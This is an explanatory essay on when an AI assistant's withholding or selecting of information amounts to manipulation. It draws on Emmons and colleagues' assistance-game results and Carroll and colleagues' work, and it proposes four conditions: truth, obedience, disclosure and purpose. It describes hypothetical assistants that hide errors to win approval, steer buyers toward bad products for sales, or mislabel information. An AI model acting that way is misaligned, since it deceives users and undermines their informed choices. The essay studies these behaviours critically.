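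Some developers promise more than this. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has said that the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and its examples of steering include selective emphasis and leaving out relevant facts. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. A sales assistant like the one in the product example would break OpenAI's rule if "agenda" includes a seller's wish for more sales. It might pass Anthropic's disclosure test, because its influence does not depend on secrecy.

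### Why a helpful assistant might hide things

A seller's assistant has an obvious reason to withhold information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) identifies three possible reasons for an assistant with exactly the same goals as its user to withhold information too.

In their model, the user and the assistant share a goal that only the user knows at first, and each sees only part of the world. The assistant *interferes with observations* if it takes an action that gives the user less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. One signal gives less information than another if the user could have produced it herself by blurring the better signal, without knowing the facts.

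An assistant's interference makes a user less certain, but it need not make her systematically wrong. Emmons and colleagues prove that a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, because she can treat the assistant like any other part of her environment. This also holds if she is unsure of the policy, as long as her prior over possible policies is calibrated.

An assistant that shares the user's goals often has a reason to reveal bad news. Suppose it tries to install software for an experiment, and the installation works half the time. The user gains 1 from running the experiment if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. If the assistant leaves error messages off, her best choice is not to run the experiment, so she gains nothing. If it turns them on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and gains 0.5 on average. An assistant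 trained to win her approval might prefer to hide the errors. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere with what the user observes if it shares her goal, it knows nothing she doesn't, and she responds optimally.

In the next example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a program. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software. It cannot send her messages, but it can pass on what it knows by removing entries from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, she has a one in four chance of picking it from the full list. If the assistant removes the other three, she always picks the right one. In every optimal solution to this example, the assistant hides the incompatible versions.

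The assistant no longer needs to hide anything if it can tell her which versions work. The interference also gives her information if she knows the assistant's policy. When she knows that it removes only incompatible versions, she can infer that everything on the shorter list will work, which she could not infer from the full list.

Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal solution always avoids interference in this broader sense, which compares policies rather than single actions. If another policy would give the user more information and otherwise have the same effects, the assistant could switch to it. The user could then blur the extra information and act as before, so the switch would make neither of them worse off.

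An assistant may also interfere with what the user sees in order to learn her preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is designed for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand of the ordinary processor. Both computers have ordinary processors, so the assistant would learn only which brand she prefers from her choice. If it makes one of them look like a graphics machine, it learns which type of processor she prefers, which will help it choose a computer for her later.

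The assistant has this reason to interfere only if she picks the option she likes best. She could instead use her choice as a code, picking the first computer if she prefers graphics machines and the second if she doesn't, but she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand. Telling the assistant what she wants is more natural. If both can communicate freely, at least one optimal solution involves no interference, even when she takes everything she sees at face value.

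**Making decisions easier.** The third reason is that people make mistakes, especially when two options seem almost equally good. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth nothing. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so that she expects it to be worth 4. She picks the better setting with probability

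1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the difference in value she expects and β measures how reliably she chooses. With β = 1, she gets 3.93 on average from the summary and 3.86 from the manual. The summary makes her slightly less reliable when 7 is at stake but much more reliable when only 1 is.

This incentive remains even if she knows the assistant's policy and neither of them has private information. It does not shrink steadily as she becomes more reliable. In this example, the summary is better only when β is above about 0.77, because a less reliable user benefits more from knowing when the stakes are high. The incentive disappears for a perfectly rational user, who always picks the better setting and gets 4 either way.

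### How much hiding helps

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. The user sees the first attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the second attribute of some of them. The assistant can hide products from her but cannot speak to her. She chooses based on what she sees.

When the assistant knew two of the second attributes and the user chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four products, which in effect made the choice for her. When the user chose more reliably, hiding too many products kept her from using what she knew. Simple arithmetic gives the average results for a user who always picks the product with the highest visible attribute.

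| Products hidden | Average value if the assistant has no extra knowledge | Average value if it knows every second attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If the assistant could tell her all five second attributes, she would get 1.48 on average, more than she would get with any amount of hiding. An assistant that can talk therefore has much less excuse for hiding information from a user who can use it.

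All these results concern ideal assistants that share the user's goals. Emmons and colleagues expect real assistants to interfere for a mix of good and bad reasons, and a user who notices that something is missing may not be able to tell whether the reason was good or bad.

### Four conditions and five cases

A designer who wanted to avoid manipulating users could require an assistant to meet four conditions:

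1. **Truth:** its statements are true.
2. **Obedience:** following its advice is best for a user who knows its policy.
3. **Disclosure:** its influence would survive if she learned its policy and what the policy is for.
4. **Purpose:** it does not choose its messages to serve ends other than hers.

Disclosure here covers the policy but not the private facts behind each message. The route adviser described earlier would keep its influence if drivers read its code, but lose it if they learned which road was clear. Influence can also survive disclosure without satisfying obedience, because people don't always do what is best for them. For example, a guilt trip can still work on someone who sees through it and would do better to refuse.

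| Case | Truth | Obedience | Disclosure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's assistant that leaves an informed buyer no gain | Yes | Yes, barely | Yes | No |
| True facts selected to please | Yes | Not if she takes them at face value | Partly | Depends on what she wants |
| One of several accurate forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on why the assistant chose it |
| Results withheld so that users explore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for the user who explores |
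| Incompatible versions removed from a list | Depends on the label | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The seller's assistant can meet the truth condition by saying "50 percent" instead of "buy", since half of the products it describes this way are good. It meets the disclosure condition because the informed shopper knows its policy. It fails only the purpose condition, because it recommends products it knows to be bad in order to sell them. Incentive compatibility would therefore rule out manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account or Noggle's, but not on Klenk's.

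An assistant that picks true facts to support whatever the user already believes does worse. The user should not take its selection at face value. If she knows the policy, she will discount the selection, although some of its influence remained in the simulations described earlier. The policy may serve someone who wants encouragement before an exam, but it does not serve someone who wants to know whether a vaccine is safe.

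In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent were all accurate. If a newspaper's AI announces 90 percent to sell more papers, it fails only the condition on purpose. But if an AI reaches 90 percent only because its corrections happened to start at 70, it did not choose that forecast for any purpose, so it meets all four conditions. It still causes a run on the bank, so the conditions cannot exclude every harmful influence.

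The assistant that withholds results so that people try a new option is harder to judge. The second user does worse than she would if the first user's result were public, and the benefit goes to later users. But suppose ten people had to choose a policy before knowing their places in the queue. Each person's expected payoff would be about 0.73 if the assistant hid the results and 0.65 if it published them, so all ten would choose to have them hidden. The assistant fails the purpose condition if that condition applies to each message separately, but arguably meets it if the condition applies to the policy as a whole.

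An assistant that removes incompatible versions serves the user's ends, but labelling the resulting list "all available versions" would be false. Making an ordinary computer look like a graphics machine fails the truth condition, even though the assistant does it for the user's benefit and she would have reason to give the same answer if she knew. Some people would call this manipulation anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

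### Influence that the user understands and accepts

Someone could object that the fourth condition asks too much. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. They say she is being coerced if she knows but doesn't assent. The informed shopper knows exactly what her assistant is doing, and nobody forces her to buy. People can even ask for influence, for example by telling a recommendation service to get them to study more mathematics.

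This is a good defence of influence that someone has requested, but it doesn't settle the shopper's case. She knows about the influence and doesn't approve of it, and she may follow the assistant's recommendations while wishing she had an honest one. But she can always decline to buy, so she isn't coerced, if coercion means leaving someone only one acceptable choice.

The reply therefore needs to separate accepting a recommendation from accepting the policy behind it. One test is whether the user would choose the policy over an honest one, given the choice. The shopper would refuse, because she would gain from honest advice but gains nothing from the sales assistant's. The drivers with the route adviser might accept, because its private recommendations shorten their average trip. By this standard, influence that the user understands and accepts is not manipulative, but obeying a recommendation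 does not by itself show that she accepts the influence.

It is also hard to establish that real users understand an assistant's policy. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may be wrong about how a system works, and that asking them whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Many participants in the sponsored-books experiment saw a warning and apparently did not take it in.

### Does predicting a reaction amount to manipulation?

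An adviser that can reliably predict how a user will react to anything it might say can foresee how each possible answer will influence her. Even the choice between slides and plain text could change what she does. Some people conclude that such an adviser cannot avoid manipulating her, but then a very capable assistant would manipulate every user it spoke to, and the four conditions would be pointless.

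The argument confuses foreseeing an effect with choosing a message because of that effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones is on a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, and he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. He cannot excuse this by saying that some bumping was inevitable. The encyclopedia uses the example against people who defend deliberate nudges by saying that some influence is unavoidable. The example works equally well in the other direction, because being bound to bump into people doesn't mean that Jones shoved every passenger he touched.

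An observer can sometimes tell the two apart by asking whether the adviser would change its message if it expected a different reaction. Suppose the shopper becomes more cautious and buys only if a product is at least 60 percent likely to be good. An honest assistant still recommends the good products and no others. To keep persuading her, the sales assistant has to reduce the share of bad products it recommends from 3/7 to 2/7, so its predictions about her were guiding its advice. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar idea by Kenton and colleagues, who roughly count a system as an agent if it would behave differently when its actions had different effects.

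Good advisers also use predictions. A teacher who expects a student to misunderstand an explanation chooses a clearer one, and the helpful assistant in Emmons and colleagues' example chose the summary because it expected the user to make mistakes with the manual. So it matters whose goals the choice of message serves, as well as whether a prediction guides it. An assistant helps the user if it rewrites a warning because she would not understand it, but not if it rewrites the warning because she would understand it and cancel her order.

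A doctor has to describe the risks of an operation, and any wording may affect the patient's decision. She could state both the survival rate and the death rate in a fixed order for every patient, whatever she expects them to choose. Developers can do something similar by training an assistant as though its messages had no effect on the user's beliefs or preferences. The forecasters described earlier, whose forecasts count towards their score only when nobody reads them, are one example.

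This removes the assistant's reason to plan around her reactions, but the developer may still have one. Carroll and colleagues warn that a company that repeatedly retrains and adjusts a recommendation system may end up favouring versions whose influence on users is profitable, even if none of those versions plans that influence. A user who wants to know what purpose her assistant's messages serve therefore also needs to know how its developer chooses which version to keep.
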